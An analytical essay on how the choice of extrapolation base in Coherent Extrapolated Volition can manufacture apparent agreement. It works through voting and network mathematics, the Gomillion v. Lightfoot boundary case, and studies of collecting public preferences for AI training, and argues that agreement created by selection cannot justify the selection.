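# Choosing whose values an AI extrapolates so that they agree: selection, circularity and legitimacy

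## How leaving people out raises measured agreement

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on the extrapolated volitions of humankind where they agree, or cohere. The proposal is usually called CEV. The people whose volitions the AI combines are its extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base is all of humankind, but whoever designs the AI could choose a smaller one, and since the AI acts only where the base agrees, that choice affects what it does.

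Changing who belongs to a base changes how much its members agree, even if nobody changes their mind. The size of the effect depends on how one measures agreement. The models below are illustrations with hypothetical people and round numbers, because nobody has yet extrapolated anyone's volition. Their arithmetic is elementary, and most of it closely resembles published work on voting and networks.

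### Removing the least agreeing member

Two people in a group of $n$ agree on a question if their extrapolated volitions favor the same answer, and mean pairwise agreement, $A$, is the share of all pairs in the group that agree. *Measuring consensus and voter influence in ternary preferences* (Albano, García-Lapresta and colleagues, 2026) defines nearly the same quantity for voters who rank options and sort them into acceptable, neutral and unacceptable. Its measure is one minus the average distance between two voters, and it applies to any subgroup of at least two, so a group can be compared with its parts. In one of the paper's examples, four voters form two pairs. The voters within each pair have identical preferences, which are the exact opposite of the other pair's. The group of four scores 1/3, and leaving out either pair raises the score to 1.

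To see what a single departure does, write $a_k$ for the share of the other members with whom person $k$ agrees. The group contains $A\,n(n-1)/2$ agreeing pairs, and $k$ belongs to $(n-1)a_k$ of them. When $k$ leaves, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ pairs remain, so the new mean $A'$ is

$$A' = \frac{nA - 2a_k}{n-2}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad A' - A = \frac{2(A - a_k)}{n-2}.$$

Agreement rises if $k$ agreed with the others less than the average pair did, and falls if $k$ agreed more. Now, the average of $a_k$ over all the members is $A$ itself, since each agreeing pair counts once for each of its two people. Somebody must therefore sit at or below $A$. It follows that removing the least agreeing member never lowers $A$ in any group of three or more, and always raises it unless every member agrees with the rest to the same degree. (The formula also holds if agreement is a matter of degree, say the share of many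 questions on which two people give the same answer.)

The formula does not limit how many people a designer can leave out. The mean over a group's pairs cannot exceed the value of its best pair, so a designer who cares only about $A$ can always do at least as well with two people as with two billion. If people are points and agreement is a line between two points, $A$ is what network researchers call edge density. *A Survey on the Densest Subgraph Problem and its Variants* (Lanciano, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2023) rejects edge density as a goal at the start because any two connected points already maximize it. One person alone has nobody to disagree with and counts as coherent by default, but individuals have conflicting wishes too, and a designer could in principle leave out some of those as well.

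Excluding one person from a large base can raise agreement only slightly. Albano and colleagues show that a lone dissenter in an otherwise unanimous group lowers the group's consensus by $2/n$, and the removal formula gives the same figure. That is 0.2 in a group of ten and 0.002 in a group of a thousand. In a base of billions, a boundary therefore has to leave out a sizable share of people to raise $A$ noticeably.

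Albano and colleagues measure each voter's contribution to consensus, averaged over all the subgroups that the voter could join. One of them had earlier proposed a way to reach group decisions that selects people purely by such contributions. *Favoring Consensus and Penalizing Disagreement in Group Decision Making* (García-Lapresta, 2008) describes a procedure in which decision makers grade a set of options and each receives an index of how much he or she adds to the agreement. The procedure discards the opinions of everyone with a negative index, then starts again with those who remain, and repeats this until nobody's index is negative. It also gives more weight to the remaining people who agree more, which amounts to partially excluding the others.

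Researchers who study elections also consider deleting voters, but for a more innocent reason. They often want preferences to be single-peaked, meaning that the options can be lined up so that every voter likes an option less the farther it lies from that voter's favorite. Real preferences rarely fit this pattern. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) suggests that a few deletions might fix this, because one voter got confused, a few do not understand what a tax is, or some hold non-standard theories of taxation. A confused voter has made a mistake, but a voter with a non-standard theory simply disagrees. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) goes further and describes the "maverick" voters who spoil the structure as people whose preferences are "determined for instance by race, religion, or gender".

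In this work, the number of deletions is usually the finding. It measures how far an electorate is from having the structure, which need not involve agreement. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives an example with 202 voters in which deleting two makes the rest perfectly single-peaked. Of the 200 left, a hundred rank five options in one order and a hundred rank them in reverse, so just under half of the pairs of remaining voters agree.

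### Six against four

Suppose ten people split six to four on one question. Of the 45 pairs, 15 lie within the six and 6 within the four, so $A$ is 21/45. Each of the four agrees with three of the nine others, and each of the six agrees with five. The removal rule therefore starts with the four, and it continues with them because each removal leaves the rest of the four with fewer people who agree with them.

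| People removed | $A$ if they come from the four | $A$ if they come from the six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21/45 = 0.47 | 21/45 = 0.47 |
| 1 | 18/36 = 0.50 | 16/36 = 0.44 |
| 2 | 16/28 = 0.57 | 12/28 = 0.43 |
| 3 | 15/21 = 0.71 | 9/21 = 0.43 |
| 4 | 15/15 = 1 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| 5 | | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 6 | | 6/6 = 1 |

Each removal raises $A$ by more than the one before, from 0.03 for the first of the four to 0.29 for the last, so a designer who has started leaving people out has more and more reason to continue.

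Both columns end at 1. A base made of the six is unanimous, and so is a base made of the four, but the two groups want opposite things. If perfect agreement is what qualifies a base, both qualify, and $A$ can't be used to choose between them. The only asymmetry is in how $A$ changes as people are removed one at a time from the full ten. It rises with each removal on the way to the six, but dips before rising on the way to the four. A step-by-step procedure that accepts only increases in $A$ would therefore keep the larger camp, but a designer who chooses the whole base at once could still pick the four.

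The route does not help with an even split either. If the ten divide five to five, everyone agrees with four of the nine others, and removing any one person leaves $A$ at 4/9. But that person's camp is now the smaller one, so its members agree with the fewest others, and the rule goes on to remove them all. The tie-break that chose the first person to remove therefore determines what the base will want, even though that removal did not change $A$.

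In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) use this effect to measure polarization. They sort voters into two like-minded groups and take the difference between the agreement inside those groups and the agreement of the whole electorate. In a test case with two equal parties that approve of entirely different candidates, four of their six agreement indices are 0 and all three of their polarization indices are 1. Applied to the choice of whose values an AI extrapolates, this difference measures how much agreement a designer could gain by keeping only one group. A chosen base can therefore show high agreement even when the population is deeply divided, which is also when choosing the base raises measured agreement most.

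### When opposition counts for more than support

Mean pairwise agreement gives a minority no special protection. Yudkowsky's proposal gives it some, by making coherence easier to counter than to create. A simple model of this scores a wish by its number of supporters minus $w$ times its number of opponents, with $w$ greater than 1. This formula is not in Yudkowsky's text, and it ignores how strongly people feel and how muddled their wishes are, both of which he takes into account.

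If 60 people support something and 40 oppose it, and opposition has weight $w = 2$, the score is $60 - 80 = -20$, and the AI should leave the matter alone. Excluding 11 of the opponents makes the score positive, at $60 - 58 = 2$. Excluding all 40 raises it to 60.

Removing an opponent from the base adds $w$ to the score. Removing all 40 adds 40 points with $w = 1$, 80 with $w = 2$, and 200 with $w = 5$. So the weight that protects dissenters inside the base also increases the gain from excluding them. However, a higher weight means that more people must be removed before the score turns positive: 11 of the 40 with $w = 2$, 21 with $w = 3$, and 29 with $w = 5$. Leaving out 29 people in a hundred is harder to overlook than leaving out 11, which gives dissenters some protection if someone is checking who was left out.

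Once all the opponents are excluded, $w$ has no effect, so the score is 60 whether the rule gives opposition double weight or a hundredfold weight. The 40 opponents, as a base of their own, would score 40 for the opposite wish. A designer who can choose the base and wants the highest score will therefore choose the 60, and the larger side wins. Yudkowsky expressly denied that coherence is a simple majority vote, but his asymmetric weighting gives the same result as one when the designer can choose whom to include.

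Yudkowsky's own illustration shows how much the score can depend on a small minority. He writes that a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might be countered by a strong and unmuddled preference of 10 percent. For that to happen in the model, each member of the 10 percent must count for at least six members of the 60 percent. Leaving out the 10 percent then raises the score from zero or below to 60. The rule gives the most protection to minorities who care most and have thought most clearly, so excluding them raises the score most. This is possible only if someone treats the base as a choice instead of fixing it as humankind, as Yudkowsky proposed.

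Adding people can also raise measured agreement. In the 60-to-40 case with $w = 2$, adding 21 supporters makes the score positive, as does removing 11 opponents. A newcomer who agrees with a share $a$ of the $n$ existing members changes mean pairwise agreement $A$ by $2(a - A)/(n+1)$, so $A$ rises whenever $a$ is greater than $A$. Adding people raises $A$ more slowly than removing them does. In the ten-person group, adding ten people who side with the six raises $A$ from 0.47 to 0.66, adding fifty raises it to 0.87, and no number of additions raises it to 1 while the four remain. But nobody can complain of having lost their place, and a designer can describe the change as making the base more inclusive. Counting existing supporters more heavily has much the same effect as adding copies of them.

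### Large unanimous groups always exist

Agreement might still seem significant if the group is large enough. Several million people agreeing on all of ten hard questions looks like a discovery, even if two people agreeing does not.

With enough people and few enough questions, some large group is certain to agree on every answer. Ten yes-or-no questions allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different sets of answers. If we sort 8 billion people by the answers that their extrapolated volitions give, the groups cannot all be smaller than average, so at least one has 8 billion divided by 1,024, or about 7.8 million, members or more. In general, for $n$ people and $q$ yes-or-no questions, some unanimous group has at least $n/2^q$ members. This is an application of the pigeonhole principle, and the result doesn't depend on human nature or on what the questions are about.

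The guarantee is weakest when people's views are spread evenly over all the possible answers, but even then 7.8 million people give each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. A designer could then choose any set of ten answers first and always find a group that agrees with it. So the existence of a large coherent group is no evidence for its answers, because some such group would have existed whatever the better answers were. This problem is separate from the agreement that turns up by chance when someone tries many bases.

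The guaranteed group shrinks as the list of questions grows, from about 7,600 people with twenty questions to eight with thirty and one with 33. If millions of people agreed on a hundred varied questions, that would therefore show that their answers were correlated, probably through some common cause, but it would not show whether that cause was wisdom.

Real preferences are often similar, which makes large agreeing groups easier to find than the worst case suggests. In *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) searched for the largest sets of voters who rank a set of options in the same order. In a survey of 5,000 people and ten kinds of sushi, 88.3 percent preferred fatty tuna to cucumber roll, and 43.4 percent shared the same order of four kinds. Four items have 24 possible orders, so in the worst case the largest agreeing group would be only about 4 percent.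 The shared order also followed the price of the sushi. The agreeing group shrinks as the number of items rises. In a small example from the paper, with six voters and six candidates, five voters agree on the order of one pair, four agree on an order of three candidates, and three agree on an order of four.

When the questions are fixed, the largest group of voters who agree is easy to find by sorting the voters by their answers. Janeczko and colleagues prove that if the searcher can also choose which options to ask about, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They still solved it for the sushi data with standard optimization software. Controlling both the people and the questions also gives a designer far more ways to produce agreement.

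Even the counting method can create agreement. One index that Faliszewski and colleagues test counts shared disapproval as agreement, and gives 0.97 to an election where each of sixty voters approves of a different candidate and nobody else. Those voters agree only in rejecting nearly every candidate. A designer could get the same result by padding a list of questions with options that nobody wants.

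Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008), in *Voting in agreeable societies*, prove related guarantees from assumptions about how preferences are arranged. The possible positions lie on a line, and each voter approves of an unbroken stretch of it. If among every $m$ voters some $k$ approve of a common position, then some position has the approval of at least $n(k-1)/(m-1)$ of all $n$ voters. Their example is a street with fourteen restaurants where every resident eats only at the nearest five. Any three residents make fifteen choices among fourteen restaurants, so at least two of them must share one, and by the theorem at least half the town eats at some single restaurant. This agreement arises because each person chooses five places on a short street, regardless of how good the food is.

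### Minimum sizes, rewards for size and thresholds

A minimum group size is the obvious way to avoid giving an AI the wishes of only the two people who agree best. In the group of ten, a minimum of four or less leaves the six and the four tied at 1. A minimum of five or six gives the decision to the six. A minimum of seven adds one of the four to the six, and $A = 0.71$ whichever of the four is added. A minimum of ten includes everyone, and $A$ returns to 0.47. The designer who sets the minimum therefore in effect chooses among these outcomes.

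Requiring a group to include more than half the population prevents two unanimous groups with opposite wishes from both qualifying, because they would have to share a member. But the rule still permits leaving out nearly half of humanity, and it favours the majority on whatever question the designer asks. A lower minimum may sound large but rule out less. If the test is ten yes-or-no questions, for example, some unanimous group will always meet any minimum below 7.8 million people.

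Lanciano and colleagues survey versions of the dense-group problem that ask for exactly $k$ members, at least $k$ or at most $k$. In every version, whoever poses the problem chooses $k$. All three are computationally hard to solve exactly, but this is a weak safeguard because approximate methods exist and a designer who can see where the camps lie doesn't need an algorithm.

Rewarding size is more promising, since it removes the pull towards a pair. The standard measure in the network literature divides the number of agreeing pairs by the number of members. For the six it gives $15/6 = 2.5$, for all ten $21/10 = 2.1$, for the four $6/4 = 1.5$, and for an agreeing pair only 0.5. The larger camp therefore scores higher than the smaller one, but it also still scores higher than the full ten. Removing the first of the four lowers the score from 2.1 to 2.0, and the score recovers only when the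 third has gone. The usual fast method, greedy peeling, gets past this dip because it keeps removing the member with the fewest connections until almost nobody is left, and then picks the highest-scoring group it passed through.

One can also adjust the size of the reward. *In Search of Dense Subgraphs* (2019) describes a measure that takes the number of agreeing pairs and subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of all the pairs in the group. It calls $\alpha$ a tuning parameter and reports no general consensus on such alternative measures. For the ten people the score is $21 - 45\alpha$, and for the six it is $15 - 15\alpha$. The best-scoring group includes everyone until $\alpha$ rises past 0.2, when it loses the other four people at once, and nothing about the ten people determines which side of 0.2 $\alpha$ should be on.

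Small minorities are the most likely to be left out under this measure. In a large population with two camps, a minority that makes up a share $m$ of everyone is kept only if $\alpha$ is below $m/(2-m)$. That threshold is 0.25 for a minority of 40 percent, about 0.05 for 10 percent, and about 0.005 for 1 percent. A designer could set $\alpha$ low enough to keep even the smallest group, but the measure would then barely respond to disagreement and would no longer select people for agreeing.

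The last repair is to give up maximizing and accept any base whose agreement reaches some threshold. This removes the incentive to exclude the last dissenter. Suppose a hundred people are split 60 to 40, so that $A$ is about 0.52, and the designer chooses the largest base that passes. At a threshold of 0.5 everyone stays. At 0.75 the base keeps the 60 and only ten of the 40, and at 0.9 it keeps the 60 and only three of the 40. Any three of the 40 would give the same agreement on the question at issue, so the designer may pick them for their views on something else and still say that the base includes dissenters. If the base doesn't have to be the largest that passes, the threshold doesn't even determine which side prevails, because the 40 by themselves pass any threshold.

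A threshold works differently if the designer first fixes the base on other grounds and may not redraw it. If the hundred people then fall short of 0.75, the AI does not act on the wish. The threshold therefore controls how cautious the AI is and no longer affects who counts.

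## The ways a boundary comes to follow agreement, with cases from AI training

The designers in the models above could read everyone's answers and exclude whoever disagreed. A real boundary can come to follow agreement less directly, through a rule about prizes, a screening question or a formula for weights, even if the people who drew it never looked at anybody's opinions or intended the result. The routes below are ordered roughly from the easiest for an outsider to notice to the hardest. AI companies have used several of them when collecting people's views on how a model should behave. Those cases are only parallels to extrapolation, because the companies asked people what they think now, and the same people might agree more or less after learning and reflecting.

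### Naming who is left out

A rule can exclude a group by name, so that anyone who reads it can see who is missing, count them and demand a reason. That reason may still depend on agreement. Excluding "people who want to harm others" as a safety measure, for example, requires someone to decide which extrapolated wishes are harmful. If the test is how far a person's wishes lie from everyone else's, the rule selects people by agreement, even though its stated purpose is safety. García-Lapresta's procedure openly discards people for lowering the group's agreement.

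When a rule lists the people included, its effect is harder to see. If the base is "the citizens of the countries that signed the treaty", a reader has to find out which countries did not sign and what people there want.

### The city with 28 sides

In 1957 the Alabama legislature passed a law that, in form, only redefined the city limits of Tuskegee, changing them from a square to a 28-sided figure. Black citizens who had lived inside the old limits sued. According to their complaint, as set out in the US Supreme Court's *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the new line removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters or residents.

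The lower courts dismissed the suit because they believed they had no power to interfere with city limits set by a legislature. The Supreme Court reversed them. No trial had yet tested the allegations, but the justices said that, if true, they would be "tantamount for all practical purposes to a mathematical demonstration" that the legislature's only aim was to exclude Black voters from the city. They noted that the officials defending the new boundary had never suggested any municipal purpose for it. A lower court restored the old limits in 1961.

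According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Gomillion v. Lightfoot*, the state senator who wrote the act was also executive secretary of the White Citizens' Council of Alabama, a white supremacist group, and his new boundary cut the Tuskegee Institute out of the city. About 5,400 Black people lived in Tuskegee before the change, but only about 400 of them were qualified to vote. Counting only the voters whom the boundary removed therefore misses thousands of people who already had no vote. An audit of an extrapolation base could likewise miss people if it compares the base with an earlier one that had already excluded them.

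Drawing a base is more like moving people out of a city than like the usual gerrymander, in which a legislature divides voters among districts so that one side wins more seats. Suppose a city has 60 voters on one side and 40 on the other, in five districts, each with 12 voters from the larger side and 8 from the smaller. The 60 win every seat, but the 40 still vote, and anyone who adds up the district results will find their votes. If the legislature instead moves the 40 outside the city, the count is 60 to 0. A designer who leaves people out of a base and then measures agreement gets the second kind of count, which omits the dissenters entirely.

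The Supreme Court similarly distinguished the dilution of votes through inaction from a deliberate act that took the vote away. An earlier case, *Colegrove v. Green*, had involved dilution. Illinois voters complained that their votes counted for less than others' because people had moved and the state had not redrawn its districts since 1901. The justices declined to intervene.

The parallel is limited because Alabama's legislature selected people by race, and the judgment does not report how anyone in Tuskegee had voted. The case therefore shows how a boundary can remove chosen people, but not that the remaining voters agreed more. Justice Whittaker, who concurred in the result, doubted that a state abridges a person's right to vote by moving that person into another division with the same voting privileges. He would have decided the case on the ground of unlawful segregation. His doubt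 has less force when there is only one base, because the people left out have no other base to join. It would matter more if several AIs each acted for a different group, though how much power each AI had would then matter too.

### Prizewinners, contributors and "the wise"

A city with 28 sides looks suspicious on a map, and statistical tests can detect some rigged boundaries that look normal. A criterion such as "everyone who has won a major scientific prize" has no shape to inspect. The designer picks a property that seems unrelated to opinion, and an outsider sees a plausible reason for the choice. The reason may even be a good one, as some people argue it is for prizewinners.

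The criterion's effect on agreement depends on whether the property it selects for is correlated with opinion. Suppose a large population splits 60 to 40 on some question, and 10 percent of the larger camp meet the criterion but only 2 percent of the smaller one do. The base is then 88 percent on one side, and mean pairwise agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.79, without anyone having looked at people's answers. An outsider who polled only the members of the base would find strong agreement but couldn't tell where it came from without knowing the opinions of the people who failed the criterion.

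Vaguer properties leave more room to choose who is included. "Contributors to AI" could mean the people who paid for it, the engineers who built it, or everyone whose writing went into the training data, and each reading gives a different base. "The wise" is vaguer still. There is no list of wise people, so someone has to identify them, most obviously by checking whether they give sensible answers to hard questions. If the judge considers an answer sensible when it is close to their own, the people chosen as wise will agree with the judge and therefore with one another.

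Companies that hire people to evaluate a model's output face a small version of this problem. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human judgments, it screened candidates for the labeling work partly by how closely their judgments agreed with those of its own researchers (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

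Companies have good reason to screen labelers by how often they agree with the researchers, because someone who clicks at random will match the researchers on only about half of all two-way choices. But a cut-off on agreement can also reject careful people with different values. Suppose that the researchers' answers are fixed and that a careful labeler picks the answer they didn't intend on one question in ten. A careful labeler who shares all the researchers' views matches them 90 percent of the time. One who disagrees with them on a fifth of the questions matches them $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74$ percent of the time. A cut-off at 80 percent rejects both this dissenter and the random clicker, while a cut-off at 60 percent rejects only the clicker.

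Asking some questions twice would separate the two better. Both careful labelers would repeat their earlier answer 82 percent of the time if their slips are independent, and the clicker would do so half the time. This tests for carelessness without using the researchers' opinions. It would not detect a careful labeler who misunderstands the task, so a company might still want some comparison with a reference answer, but it could limit that comparison to questions with a factual answer.

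### Who gets as far as taking part

Even a study open to everyone includes only people who can read the questions and are willing to answer them. The designer chooses the language, the recruiting channel and the background knowledge required. Outsiders usually see the sample described as representative and have to look in the methods section for the conditions for taking part.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Members of the public proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers then trained a language model on the result. A survey firm had recruited the 1,002 participants, all US adults, to match the country's adult population by age, gender, income and geography. The firm's tools did not allow matching by race.

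Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and read news about it in the last four months. Huang and colleagues added these conditions because their pilot studies had attracted a lot of spam. They assumed this would not bias the sample too much, since a March 2023 survey had found that 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But these conditions are much stricter than having heard of ChatGPT, so probably well under 58 percent of adults could have met them.

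Nobody can tell from the votes whether this screen raised agreement, because the people screened out never voted. People who follow AI news might share a view of what chatbots should do, or they might disagree more than others because they have thought about it. Any filter on participation has this problem, whereas a designer who drops dissenters from a finished survey still has their answers to compare.

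OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other requirements introduced selection bias. In a country where mainly better-educated people read English, the requirement may well select for opinions associated with education.

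Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected in advance, and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

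That figure measures people's agreement with a document, which can be higher than their agreement with each other. Two people who each match a reference on 80 percent of the same questions might match each other on as few as 60 percent, because they can depart from it on different questions. The ranker is also not an independent reference. OpenAI notes that it had earlier trained the underlying model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Model Spec.

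### Weights near zero

A designer who controls the weights can raise measured agreement without removing anyone from the base. If each of the 40 in the earlier split of 60 and 40 counts as a twentieth of a person, the smaller camp has a total weight of 2 against 60, and a weighted version of mean pairwise agreement comes to 0.94. The membership list still has all hundred names on it, so an outsider can't detect the reweighting unless the list also gives the weights.

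Weights can also come from a formula that nobody designed to silence anyone. In *Collective alignment*, participants ranked responses and also rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could add criteria of their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into scores for judging a model's output. One of its two scoring rules weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it.

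If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, the average is 0, so the criterion has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it. A criterion that everyone mildly favors, with a rating of 3, counts for more. The most contested criteria therefore drop out of the score, even though every participant has an equal vote on each criterion they rate.

The fourth root has a smaller effect. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. That seems reasonable, since 16 ratings are better evidence than one. However, the researchers did not show anyone else the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so each had only its author's rating. An objection missing from the ready-made criteria could therefore enter the score only with the weight of a single rating.

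### Keeping the people and dropping the question

A designer can also leave everyone's weight unchanged and discard the questions on which people disagree. This excludes no one from the base but can produce the same appearance of agreement. AI developers have discarded disputed questions more openly than they have selected people.

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates along with statements that they judged to be nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They then used Polis, a platform for online deliberation, to sort the voters into opinion groups by how similarly they had voted. There turned out to be two. For each statement $s$ they calculated what Polis calls group-aware consensus, the product over all groups $g$ of the estimated share of the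 group that agrees:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Multiplying the groups' rates of support gives a small group much more influence than counting voters does. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. A statement supported by 95 percent of the large group and 50 percent of the small one has the support of 90.5 percent of all voters, but scores only 0.475. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group scores 0.74, despite having fewer supporters overall. The measure therefore somewhat resembles Yudkowsky's asymmetry between support and opposition, applied to statements.

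Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing set of principles, its "constitution", contained that many, and they wanted a text of similar size so that training would work. The lowest score included was 0.723. Nobody had decided that this was enough agreement, and the researchers write that there was no true reference point for a threshold. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public's would have included more contested ideas.

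Two of the rejected statements are direct opposites. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough agreement across the two groups. Both were among the 21 statements the researchers wrote to start the voting. The finished constitution has separate instructions to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, but doesn't rank them. A chatbot still has to answer when they conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

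They also conclude that the public was not very polarized about how a chatbot should behave. The threshold did not produce that result, because they measured polarization across all 275 statements before selecting any for agreement. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median was 0.25. Still, many of the statements say that an AI should be honest, kind or helpful, which few people would vote against. Removing hateful statements earlier probably took out some divisive ones as well.

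Huang and colleagues compared the model trained on the selected public statements with one trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The first model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to survey questions on political topics were slightly less like those of Americans, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If they are right, training on the public's shared principles made the model a little less representative of the public on contested topics. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the consensus threshold, however, because the two constitutions differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect would require training a second model on the public's statements without the threshold.

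*CoVal* offers a closer comparison, though of scores rather than trained models. Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the same participants' criteria. The full version averages 15.4 criteria per prompt and keeps contradictory ones. The core version has at most four per prompt, chosen to be highly rated and compatible with one another. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. One criterion in the full list requires the model to state a clear moral objection and another requires a neutral, non-judgmental tone, but the core list contains neither. For a question about universal basic income, the full list includes criteria that favor a one-sided answer and others that favor a balanced one, while the core list favors only a balanced answer.

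Filtering for compatibility does not always remove controversial criteria. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people deny. It should also avoid expressing personal opinions, and it isn't obvious how a model could do both. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

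They tested both versions on 982 people, who ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time under either version. Against the crowd's combined ranking, the full version got 75 percent of the pairs right and the core version 76 percent. On the responses from the original survey, the full version got 61 percent and the core version 58. So cutting about fifteen criteria to four hardly reduced predictive accuracy.

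This is reassuring if the aim is to predict the crowd, but it is weaker evidence that the pruning did no harm to people with unusual views. The combined ranking averages over everyone who ranked the responses, so a view that few people hold barely changes it, and a score that ignored those people could predict it just as well. Checking whether the pruning hurt them would require testing how well each version predicts their rankings alone.

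In its 2025 survey, OpenAI similarly concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements among participants to future research. In an automated part of the process, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec, tested them with the ranker and selected those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings. This method at least adjusts the rules to fit the participants instead of selecting participants who already agree with the rules. But a change that pleases seventy people and annoys thirty can also raise average agreement, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants.

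An outsider who sees only the popular principles cannot detect any of this, because that requires the list of rejected ones. Both groups of researchers published enough data for others to check. A company that published only the winning principles could truthfully report high support for each.

### Sorting people into groups that agree

A population can also look coherent if the designer sorts all its members into clusters and measures agreement only within each. In the group of ten that splits six to four, $A$ is 0.47 overall but 1 within each camp, so someone who sees only the cluster figures would not know that the ten are divided. The designer chooses how to measure similarity and, in most methods, how many clusters to make.

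The clusters need not correspond to anything real. If people's opinions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, two people picked at random differ by 33 points on average. If the designer cuts the line at 50, the average difference within each half is 17 points, and with four equal pieces it falls to about 8. A method such as k-means, which Polis uses, sorts people into however many groups it is set to find, whether or not natural groups exist. High agreement within a cluster is therefore poor evidence of anything except that the sorting worked. Agreement on questions not used in the sorting, or agreement between clusters, would be more informative.

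Polis looks for agreement of that last kind. Huang and colleagues used clusters in their experiment to find where people differed, then required a statement to have support in both. This is nearly the opposite of picking one cluster and acting on its wishes. But the number of clusters still matters a great deal. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 oppose a statement and the rest support it. If the method sorts people into two groups of 500, with all the opponents in one, group-aware consensus is $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. If it puts the 50 opponents in a third group by themselves, the score drops to about 0, although nobody has changed a vote. The sorting therefore determines whether a minority only slightly lowers a larger group's support or has something like a veto.

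A proposal called "Coherent, Extrapolated and Clustered Volition" also applies clustering to extrapolated volition. Any such scheme has to settle what an AI should do with the clusters. If the AI acts only where all of them agree, the clusters work as they do in Polis, and much depends on how many there are. If it acts separately for each cluster, it can do so only in matters that do not affect the others, which excludes decisions such as whether to build more weapons or settle other planets. If it acts for the largest or most unified cluster, it leaves everyone else out. In all three cases, agreement within a cluster does not show that its wishes are right or that other people should accept them.

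### Adding people who agree

Enlarging the base is the hardest route to object to, especially if the people who join were unjustly absent before. One example is *Hunter v. Pittsburgh*, an older case that the Supreme Court recalled in *Gomillion*, about the merger of the city of Allegheny into its larger neighbor. A majority of Allegheny's voters objected. Their city had already paid for many civic improvements, and they expected higher taxes to pay for the ones Pittsburgh was still planning. The Court rejected their claims based on those taxes.

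Objectors who are a majority in a small city can become a minority, without losing a vote, when the city merges with a larger one. If 60 of a city's 100 voters oppose a plan, and the city merges with one where all 300 voters support it, the opposition falls from 60 percent to 15. A new resident who looked only at the merged city would see a broad consensus. To learn that most voters in the old city objected, the resident would need to know where the old boundary was and how people inside it voted.

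A designer might also enlarge the extrapolation base to include future generations or other minds that do not exist yet, and there are serious moral reasons for doing so. But nobody can ask them anything, so the designer has to model what they would want. If the designer bases that model on the existing majority's values, each addition works like adding another copy of a majority member.

Newcomers can also test agreement if their recruiters don't know their opinions. In the *CoVal* test, 297 of the 982 participants were newcomers, from 31 countries, who had not helped write the criteria. The scores correctly predicted their individual choices about as often as the returning participants' choices, a little over 60 percent of the time. That accuracy is modest, but Hitzig and colleagues did not get it by choosing newcomers who already agreed.

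## Why agreement cannot justify the group that produces it

A designer who has chosen a base because its members agree may still want to offer their agreement as the reason for acting on their wishes. That reasoning is circular:

1. The AI may act on a wish because the members of the base would agree on it.
2. The designer chose those members because they would agree.
3. If people's extrapolated volitions had been different, the designer would have chosen different members, who would also have agreed, perhaps on the opposite wish.
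4. The designer was therefore going to end up with a base that agrees, whatever its members wanted.
5. So the fact that they agree is no reason to act on this wish rather than the opposite one.

Step 3 assumes that some acceptable group would always have agreed. The pigeonhole argument guarantees this if there are enough people and few enough questions. If the search could have failed, the later steps are weaker.

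This conclusion doesn't show that the wish is bad, or that the members have no right to act on it among themselves. People who found a vegetarian commune choose one another partly because they agree, and few people would think this takes away their right to ban meat from the kitchen. Their agreement works as consent, which binds only the people who give it. A powerful AI would affect people outside its base, and the members can't consent for them.

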